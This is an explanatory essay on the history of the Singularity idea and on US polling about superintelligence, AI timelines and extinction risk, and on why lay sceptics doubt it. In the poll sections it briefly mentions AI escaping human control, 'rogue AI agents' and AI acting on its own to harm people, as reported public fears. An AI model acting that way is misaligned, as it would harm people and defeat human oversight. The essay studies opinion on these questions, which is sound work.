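# Why lay sceptics reject the Singularity, and what might change their minds

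## What does the Singularity claim say, and what counts as rejecting it?

The Singularity is the claimed point at which machines exceed human intelligence and technology changes faster than humans can understand. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). People build a system that designs AI better than they can, that system designs a better one, and progress speeds up until nobody can follow it. The idea began among mathematicians and science-fiction writers and has since spread to the heads of technology companies. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites two of them. In February 2025, Elon Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", a reference to the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. That June, Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, wrote that we were already past it.

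Many lay people find the Singularity hard to take seriously. They do not all reject the same claim, partly because the term has acquired several meanings since the 1950s.

### Origins

The mathematician John von Neumann may have been the first to use the word in this way, but the evidence is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology speeding up and seeming to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers usually print the wording as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's, and he does not make clear which of them put it that way. The idea was not entirely new. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal output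 and expected progress to shoot up toward infinity by 2025 at the latest.

The statistician I. J. Good added intelligent machines to the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each faster than the last. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended. He said it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later retellings often omit that condition.

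Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist at San Diego State University, named the idea in a 1983 magazine article and gave its best-known statement ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Intelligent computers were one route he listed, but large networks might also "wake up", people might become so closely linked with their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. He read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, and he thought such progress alone would only produce technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.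 He also wrote that authors of realistic science fiction had begun to run into "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which they could no longer work out what would happen.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the Singularity to a much wider readership with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a coming period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil's argument starts from trends, whereas Good's starts from a single invention. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expected people to merge with their machines. According to Fisher and Severini, he put the Singularity in the mid-2040s.

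### Three versions of the idea

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) noticed that people who spoke of "the Singularity" were often arguing for different things, and he sorted their views into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as they have already lived through. Its strong claim is that technological change follows curves smooth enough to forecast when particular inventions will arrive.

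Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that there is a limit to prediction, because minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything in the past. On the strong version, the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable, because to predict what they will do you would have to be as smart as they are, just as you have to play as well as a chess computer to know where it will move.

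Good and Yudkowsky himself represent the intelligence explosion view. Its core claim is the loop that Good described. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process quickly reaches superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

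The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curves for computing power to 2099 is making the kind of forecast that the strong event-horizon view rules out. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after smarter minds take it over, which contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion view.

Another confusion comes from the mathematical meaning of "singularity", which is a point where a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. Kurzweil acknowledges that his exponential curves contain no such point, because a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is finite on every date. Other growth curves do become infinite on a specific date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of the timing of an intelligence explosion, gives the example of von Foerster,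 Mora and Amiot, who in 1960 fitted world population to a curve proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t is the current date and t* is the future date on which the curve becomes infinite. They put t* at Friday, 13 November 2026.

*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, sets out how AI could in principle produce a blow-up of this kind. In one example it discusses, AI systems as capable as humans design computer chips, and they need two years of their own working time to double computing speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit inside four years. Physics would stop the series somewhere, so Chalmers uses the word "singularity" for Good's loop of machines designing better machines,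 whether or not anything goes to infinity. Recent writers tend to use more measurable definitions. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adopts the definition from Chan and colleagues, in which an intelligence explosion occurs when AI-driven progress compresses years of advances into months.

Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning, picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article, in which some "crazy nerds" expect something huge but unspecified to happen. This version contains no argument, so a person who dismisses it has not yet rejected anything that Good, Vinge or Kurzweil wrote. Pollsters who ask about "the Singularity" without explaining it may be collecting little more than reactions to this version.

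### The four claims

Dividing the idea by content, rather than by school, makes it easier to find out who believes what. It contains four claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it will come soon, that the step from roughly human-level machines to vastly better ones will be fast once it has begun, and that the effects will be far-reaching. The second claim, about the date, is easy to confuse with the third, about the length of that step. Scholars have divided the idea in other ways that cover much of the same ground. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, asks of any version which quantity is supposed to grow, whether its growth speeds up, and whether this leads to a break in human history.

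In 2010 Chalmers accepted three of the four claims, "possible", "fast" and "far-reaching", but doubted "soon". He thought superintelligence was possible, and defined it as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expected it to follow human-level AI within decades, and thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess. He thought the effects could include a cure for all known diseases or the end of the human race. But he wrote that software was the bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at better than even.

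Others reject different parts of the claim. The forum post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* treats superintelligence as nearly inevitable and its effects as enormous. It rejects only the claim that superintelligence will arrive fast, because more computing needs more energy, which physical systems take years to supply. Possibility is the only part of the claim that nobody can reject while keeping the rest.

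Whether the outcome would be good or bad is a separate question, which Fisher and Severini point out comes logically after the question of whether AI will transform society. People who accepted the Singularity claim have disagreed widely on this second question. Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge listed physical extinction among the possibilities and thought it might not be the worst of them. Kurzweil called the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian", though what he described was mostly attractive. Someone who says the idea sounds horrible has not yet said whether they think it will happen.

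### Disbelief, doubt, indifference and opposition

A lay sceptic is a person without specialist knowledge of AI who doubts or dismisses the Singularity claim. Doubters and disbelievers both qualify, but the same evidence should move them by very different amounts. In *The Singularity*, a blog post that breaks the debate into separate theses, Danaher (2012) treats acceptance as a matter of probability. Danaher thought a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion would be enough to make the subject worth attention, but felt free to ignore the chance that his car would suddenly turn into a shark. Suppose a doubter gives the claim a 10% chance, and a disbeliever considers it as unlikely as the shark, at one in a billion. Both might tick "unlikely" on a questionnaire. If they then see evidence that is five times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, the ordinary rules of probability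 imply that the doubter should move to about 36% and the disbeliever to five in a billion. The disbeliever will therefore look stubborn, despite reasoning just as well as the doubter.

Disbelief can also be narrow. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, written when Vinge's dates were still nine to sixteen years away, dismissed the Singularity as a faith that grew out of science fiction. But it grants that machine sentience is not impossible, and objects to the confidence that it is both certain and close. Some sceptics offer no rival forecast. Fisher and Severini distinguish "weak" sceptics, who make their own long-range predictions and expect slower growth, from "strong" sceptics, who think nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

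Indifference differs from disbelief. An indifferent person may never have formed a view, or may think superintelligence quite likely but give it no thought because of more immediate worries, such as paying the rent. Researchers use the word "salience" for how highly people rank an issue among the problems they care about, and an issue can have low salience even for people who fully accept the claims made about it. An observer can't easily tell this indifference from disbelief. The Popular Science essay suggests that perhaps no one in power cares about the Singularity because they recognise it as science fiction. That may be right, but they might also find it plausible and be busy with other things.

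Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming and wants governments to stop it opposes the Singularity but accepts the claim, so she is not a sceptic. Chalmers's argument allows for this position. He concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disasters, lack of interest and a deliberate decision to prevent it. Vinge thought prevention hopeless, because a country that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else got there first. If a poll asks whether superintelligence will exist by 2050, an opponent who expects a ban to hold may answer no, and her answer will be counted with that of someone who thinks a machine can never be intelligent.

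### Measuring a change of mind

Persuasion experiments use a few standard tools to measure whether a message shifts opinion. They don't test whether the Singularity claim is true, because a false message can shift opinion too.

In the simplest kind of study, researchers ask people how likely they think superintelligence is, show them an article or a video, and ask again. If the average answer rises from 30% to 38%, the article may be the reason. But dramatic news may also have broken between the two rounds, or the first questionnaire may have set people thinking. And if the researchers picked only people who gave very low answers the first time, those answers will tend to rise the second time, whatever people read in between.

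A randomised control group deals with these problems. The researchers randomly assign each participant to read either the article on AI or something unrelated, such as an article of the same length about gardening. This makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, earlier beliefs and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the AI readers go from 30% to 38% and the gardening readers from 30% to 35%, the AI article's estimated effect is three percentage points, and the other five would have happened anyway.

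A control group does not remove demand effects, which are changes in survey answers made to suit what respondents think the researcher wants. Someone who has just read two pages about dangerous machines, and is then asked about dangerous machines, can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Someone in the control group, who read about gardening, has no such clue. Researchers try to limit the problem by hiding the key question among unrelated ones, or by asking it again weeks later in what looks like a different survey. They can also measure something that costs the respondent a little, such as a donation.

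Because studies use different scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. When the answers form a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose the control group averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, and the group that read the message averages 55. The effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same 5-point shift counts as a larger effect when people's answers vary less. With a standard deviation of 10, it would be 0.5 standard deviations.

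## How many people reject it, and how has opinion moved?

About one American in four doubts that machines will ever be more intelligent than people. For *AI* (2026), YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April how likely AI is to "eventually become more intelligent than people". Of these, 10% said it already is, 20% thought it very likely and 24% somewhat likely, so 54% accepted the claim to some degree. Another 27% thought it not very likely or not likely at all, and 19% were not sure.

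That 27% is a rough count of people who reject the Singularity claim outright. But a machine slightly cleverer than the average adult would satisfy YouGov's wording, so some of the 54% may still reject superintelligence, which is much more than that. And some of the 27% may simply expect governments to ban such machines.

Other answers are hard to reconcile with these. YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) lists the results. In that poll, 61% considered it at least fairly likely that AI would keep getting better but "never surpass human intelligence", yet 63% thought it likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it". The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have considered both likely. Both can be true,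 since a machine could escape human control without being cleverer than people. But one poll found a majority for "never" and another, five months later, found a majority for "eventually", which suggests that many people have no settled view.

The answer also depends on the kind of intelligence people have in mind. YouGov (2026) found in July that 44% of Americans thought AI better than humans at factual questions, while 18% thought it worse. For complex reasoning, 33% thought it better and 28% worse. For creativity, 25% thought it better and 37% worse.

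### When people expect it

The best-known survey on timing found the public less sceptical than the experts. For *High-level machine intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans in 2018 to estimate the chance that such intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe then combined the forecasts using a method that Grace and colleagues had applied to those of AI researchers. The public's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

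The AI scientist Toby Walsh published a similar comparison in 2018, which Zhang and Dafoe cite. The median non-expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2039, while the median expert gave the same chance by 2061. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

Part of the gap in Zhang and Dafoe's comparison may come from definitions. Grace and colleagues asked experts about machines that beat all humans at all tasks, which is harder than Zhang and Dafoe's standard of beating the median human at almost all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains much, and point to a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans were again more optimistic than the experts. But the pilot described a system with the intelligence of an average human, which is also easier than the experts' target, so it does not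 rule out the difference in definitions as a cause. The experts have since moved towards the public. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a 2024 paper, the median date for AI to outperform humans at all tasks was 2047.

However, an estimate of 54% may not express much belief, because people who have no idea often write something close to 50%. People express more doubt when the questions are concrete. In spring 2026, YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, first at present and then in ten years. The table shows the share who thought AI was or would be better than the professionals at eight of them.

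| Kind of work | Better now | Better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 17% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The largest gain on the list was nine points, for medical diagnosis. If the answers are taken at face value, most Americans expected ten more years of AI development to change very little. But the scale is coarse, so a person who ticks "somewhat better" in both columns may still expect a good deal of progress. Professionals are also a higher standard than Zhang and Dafoe's median human, who cannot perform surgery. Even so, the answers are more consistent with a public that accepts that advanced AI is possible but doubts it will arrive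 soon than with the forecasts of 2018.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each respondent assigned probabilities totalling 100% to three more detailed descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that matches a capable PhD student at writing literature reviews. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

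On average, the public gave slow progress a 41% chance, moderate progress 41% and rapid progress 18%. Economists gave rapid progress 14% and superforecasters 13%, so here too the public gave slightly better odds than those experts to superhuman machines arriving soon. But these members of the public were an unusual group. Of the 1,395 people invited, 401 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $30 or $40, so people with no interest in AI had little reason to finish.

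### How fast, and how much it would change

Pollsters seldom ask how long it would take to get from human-level machines to superintelligence. The rapid scenario comes close to that question because it includes automated researchers that finish years of work in months or even days, which would resemble an intelligence explosion. But respondents had to judge the whole scenario, including robots and prize-worthy books, so the public's 18% is not an estimate for an intelligence explosion alone.

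Many polls ask whether AI is developing too fast. The answers reflect what people think of the present pace, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still say yes because they dislike what chatbots are doing to schools.

The public's economic forecasts were modest. Karger and colleagues found that the median member of the public expected the US economy to grow by 2.4% a year in the five years to 2030, the same as the recent average, and by 2.8% a year in the late 2040s. When they asked people to assume that the rapid scenario came true, the median forecast for the late 2040s rose to 4.5% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in about 16 years, against 25 years at 2.8%. This would be a boom, but far short of the twenty thousand years of progress in a century that Kurzweil predicted.

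Economists who made the same assumption forecast only 3.5%, and AI experts 5.3%. Many economists pointed to slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks, and the gradual effect of earlier general-purpose technologies on growth. Specialists as well as lay people can therefore expect machines to surpass humans within a few years and still reject the claim that the economic effects will be far-reaching, and many do.

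People report bigger expectations of AI when the question is vaguer. In YouGov's spring survey, 61% of Americans said AI would affect society "a lot" and 1% said "not at all", but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. People could give either "a lot" answer without believing in anything like the Singularity, since smartphones have also affected society a lot.

### Feelings about the Singularity by name

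Few studies have asked people what they think of the Singularity by name. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines the Singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes self-improving. The researchers recruited 159 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Participants rated their attitude to AI in general, their fear of the Singularity and other feelings about it, and the good and bad consequences they expected.

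The typical participant was uneasy. Fear averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and agreement with statements such as "Technological singularity makes me feel good" averaged 2.6. They agreed more with the listed negative consequences, such as loneliness, than with the positive ones, such as more jobs.

The researchers then calculated correlations, which run from −1, when one score always falls as the other rises, to 1, when the two always rise together. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI tended to have more good feelings about the Singularity (0.57) and to expect more good consequences from it (0.58). They also tended to fear it less (−0.30) and expect less harm from it (−0.35). People who used AI more often had a somewhat more favourable attitude to AI (0.23). More religious participants tended to expect more harm from the Singularity (0.21), as did those who could not program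 (0.16). Political orientation had no significant correlation with any of these views.

The sample was small, and 82% of participants placed themselves between the far left and the political centre, so it provides little evidence about conservatives. Because the researchers questioned everyone only once, they could not tell whether fear of the Singularity worsens attitudes to AI or the other way round. One result also looks unstable. Fear went with a worse attitude to AI in the simple correlation, but its overall effect was positive in the researchers' full statistical model. Such reversals are common when two explanatory scores are strongly correlated, as fear and feelings were here (−0.58).

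A more basic gap for the question of scepticism is that none of the scales measured how likely participants thought the Singularity was. A participant with a fear score of 5 might have been certain it was coming, or might have thought it a horrible idea that would never happen.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Many more people heard about the dangers of AI in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Pollsters began surveying people within days, and at first glance their results suggest that a great many had changed their minds.

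Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured Americans' concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Some 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73% reported in headlines. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

In a poll commissioned by Politico, the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great they thought the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% thought the risk "significant" and 26% thought it moderate. Among 2024 voters, 70% of those who chose Kamala Harris and 60% of those who chose Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk.

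CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting "on their own to harm people", and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a poll published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

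Of these polls, only Politico's measured anything close to belief. People can be very concerned about an outcome they think unlikely, so someone who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone may be counted with someone who gives it 90%. Quinnipiac's wording makes concern especially easy, because respondents need only accept that future AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The pollsters also didn't specify how AI would come to pose the threat. In another Quinnipiac question, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. A person can fear that a terrorist will use a chatbot to design a virus and still reject all four parts of the Singularity claim.

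Some people also believe AI threatens humanity without being very concerned about it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. About 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of the sample thought extinction likely and did not name AI. This pattern was already visible in 2025.

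### Has opinion moved since 2022?

To measure a trend, pollsters need to repeat a question in the same words. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare. Two American series are long enough to be useful.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew has worded the question the same way since December 2022. The 2021 version began with an explanation of what AI programs do, so the 2021 figure does not belong in the series.

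The other series measures concern about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on ...". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about this in April 2023 and found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. It repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024. YouGov (2025) covers two further rounds.

| Date | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about extinction |
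|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| November–December 2024 | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | | 45% |
| June 2026 | 52% | |

Pew's figures jumped once, by 14 points, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the December survey, so most people first heard of it or tried it between those two surveys. Pew's figures then stayed flat for three years. YouGov's fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, then returned to their starting level. The later YouGov samples are small, with margins of error near four points, so only the larger of these movements can be distinguished from chance. Neither series shows alarm growing steadily, at least up to June 2026.

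Belief that AI will eventually become more intelligent than people may even have weakened. YouGov (2023) asked about this in April 2023 and used the same wording again in 2026. In 2023 more than six in ten accepted the claim and fewer than a quarter rejected it. Three years later, 54% accepted it. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and these two also differed, for example in length. The first had only three questions and the second had dozens, and people may answer differently after twenty minutes of thinking about AI. Still, there is no sign that three years of better AI persuaded more people of this part of the Singularity claim.

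People did become more pessimistic about AI. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in the spring of 2026. Pew found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. But people did not become more convinced that AI would surpass them, so the two kinds of opinion probably need separate explanations.

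### What might have moved it

Growing use of AI is one possible influence on opinion. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who had never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. In June 2025, 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, while the public as a whole was more negative than positive. If using AI made people optimistic, wider use should have made the public more optimistic, but pessimism did not fall. Something else may have pushed opinion down at the same time, or optimists may have taken up AI first, in which case using it had little effect on anyone's views. Greater familiarity with AI doesn't always mean less worry, either. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were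 worried about extinction, compared with 36% of the whole sample.

Job fears fit the timing better. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But workers are barely more worried about their own work. YouGov found 35% of them concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI in July 2023, 35% again in June 2025 and 36% in the spring of 2026. In that last survey, only 2% of Americans said they had already lost work or pay to AI. People seem to have come to expect fewer jobs in the economy without expecting to be affected themselves, which suggests that news coverage mattered more than personal experience.

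Incidents and warnings about AI peaked in September 2026. Quinnipiac said its poll that month followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and Politico's poll came days after Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. People who profit from AI may be more persuasive when they warn about it, because they seem to be speaking against their own interest. But only about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% took the warnings for marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

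Only one comparison covers opinion before and after the summer's incidents and the week of dramatic warnings. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. Answers to the survival question might have changed more, since the warnings were about survival, but there is no identical question from before September to compare them with.

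Polls cannot separate the effects of these causes, because all of them reached the public in the same period. Between two rounds of a survey, the same person may start using a chatbot, read about layoffs and hear Altman on the radio. No comparable group of Americans lived through 2026 without any of this, so there is no control group. Opposite shifts in opinion can also cancel out in the totals. If alarming news turns 10% of the public against AI while a helpful chatbot wins over a different 10%, the total stays the same and neither cause appears to have had any effect.

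Comparing users with non-users, or people who heard the warnings with people who didn't, has the same problem, because the groups already differed. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after an incident, and still more by randomly assigning the warning each person sees.

### How much the wording matters

Poll results on AI risk often vary more with the question asked than over time. In 2018, 12% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents thought high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad for humanity, possibly to the point of extinction. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". In June 2026, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, and in September 2026, 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk of it. Much of this variation comes from the questions. For example,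 people who think extinction unlikely can still call the risk moderate, and Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had to choose one expected outcome out of several.

The answer options also affect the results. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 45% were concerned about extinction, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were worried about human survival. YouGov offered "not sure", and 18% chose it, whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among the YouGov respondents who had an opinion, 54% were concerned, which removes about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap must come from the softer phrase "could potentially threaten" and six months of news, in unknown proportions.

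Question wording matters less when the subject is the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said "too quickly" and 16% chose "not sure". The Associated Press and NORC did not offer "not sure" and found almost the same share, 64%, saying "too quickly". YouGov (2026) got a somewhat higher figure, 71%, in May. People seem much more certain of their views on the present speed of AI than of whether it will kill them.

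Answers can also be logically inconsistent. In another survey, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the 45% for AI alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the broader question should also have drawn in people who worry about nuclear weapons. Naming a specific threat probably brings to mind a danger that the general word does not.

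How people state a probability can matter far more than any of this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which took part in the five-group study, asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction. The median answer was 5% when people replied in percentages and about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower, when they replied in odds.

Very small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely, but doesn't want to rule it out, will naturally write 1% or 5%, and even 1% is a large chance for such an event. Odds let the same person give a number as small as they like, but few people have any feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion. Neither format reliably shows what the public really believes. Percentage forecasts like those of Zhang and Dafoe are therefore safer for comparing groups who answered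 in the same format than for measuring how strongly anyone believes.

Whether a poll asks for percentages or odds matters most when it tries to distinguish doubters from disbelievers. Evidence that is five times more likely if the claim is true should move someone who starts at 5% to about 21%, but someone who starts at 1 in 15 million to only about 1 in 3 million. Asking for percentages instead of odds will therefore make the public look like doubters whom good evidence could sway, rather than disbelievers.

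## What reasons do lay sceptics give, and how good are they?

Researchers have seldom asked lay sceptics why they doubt the Singularity. The closest evidence comes from two surveys about a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. The statement, signed by many prominent AI researchers, urged the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed it to Americans, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 new participants, recruited online, to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. A comment could count towards several themes.

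| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common theme was salience. Many participants would rather the world worked on climate change, but someone can hold that view and still think superintelligence likely. Younger participants gave this reason more often than older ones (43% against 28%). People who wrote that AI would not cause extinction mostly just restated their disagreement. "Not yet", the objection that AI is still weak, comes closest to a reason for doubting the Singularity. But many participants treated AI's present weakness as sufficient, without saying why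 AI would stay weak or why there would be time to react if it didn't. Some who mentioned control believed that a machine can only do what somebody has programmed it to do. Only about ten people called the danger science fiction.

Pew Research Center surveyed a much larger sample, but asked about AI's risks and benefits in general. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) covers 5,023 adults, surveyed in June 2025. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), which presents the answers people gave in their own words, reports that 57% rated the risks to society as high or very high. Their most common reason was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships (27%), followed by damage to accurate information (18%) and the difficulty of controlling AI (17%). One man in his sixties wrote that the technology would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes",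 which is close to a definition of the Singularity. Only 6% of the sample rated the risks as low, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons, so the survey provides almost no evidence about why some people are unworried by AI.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whereas she couldn't remember any film that portrayed smartphones as sinister. Science fiction may therefore have prepared people to fear AI at least as much as to laugh at it.

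People may also not know why they hold an opinion. Rethink Priorities warned that the comments might be rationalisations that people produced because they were asked for a reason. If so, an advocate who answers the stated reason won't change the sceptic's mind, and the sceptic will offer another reason.

Critics make a fuller case in essays and papers than anyone can make in an online comment. Some of their reasons concern the people who believe in the Singularity, and others concern machines and economies. Only the reasons about machines and economies bear directly on whether the Singularity will happen, because a claim can be true even if a fanatic or a salesman makes it. But Fisher and Severini note that the non-technical public has a poor grasp of how AI works and relies heavily on cues from elites. For these people, the reliability of those elites is a large part of the evidence.

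### It sounds like religion or science fiction

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) makes the most careful version of the comparison with religion. It compares the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers expected God to soon defeat evil and found a new kingdom, where people would live for ever in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect evolution to soon overcome the limits of the human body, after which people will copy their minds into machines and live for ever in a virtual world. They also suggest that computers might bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Both groups believe the change will come whatever anyone does.

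Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks these ideas spread easily in the West because the culture was already full of similar stories. Japan has had different stories. Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow objects to be sacred, and Japanese factories often had Shinto priests perform rituals when their first robots arrived.

Sceptics can reasonably argue that if people in a historically Christian culture would find the Singularity story attractive with or without evidence, the number of believers is poor evidence that it is true. Popular Science goes further and calls the Singularity "the rapture for nerds".

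But the comparison can't show that the claim is false, and Geraci doesn't try to. He considers the promises important "whether or not they are plausible". Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, first proposed that the universe began from a single dense point. Some physicists distrusted the idea because it resembled the book of Genesis, but it was right. The comparison also fits some versions of the Singularity much better than others. Good's argument about machines that design better machines includes no promise of immortality, resurrection or a good outcome.

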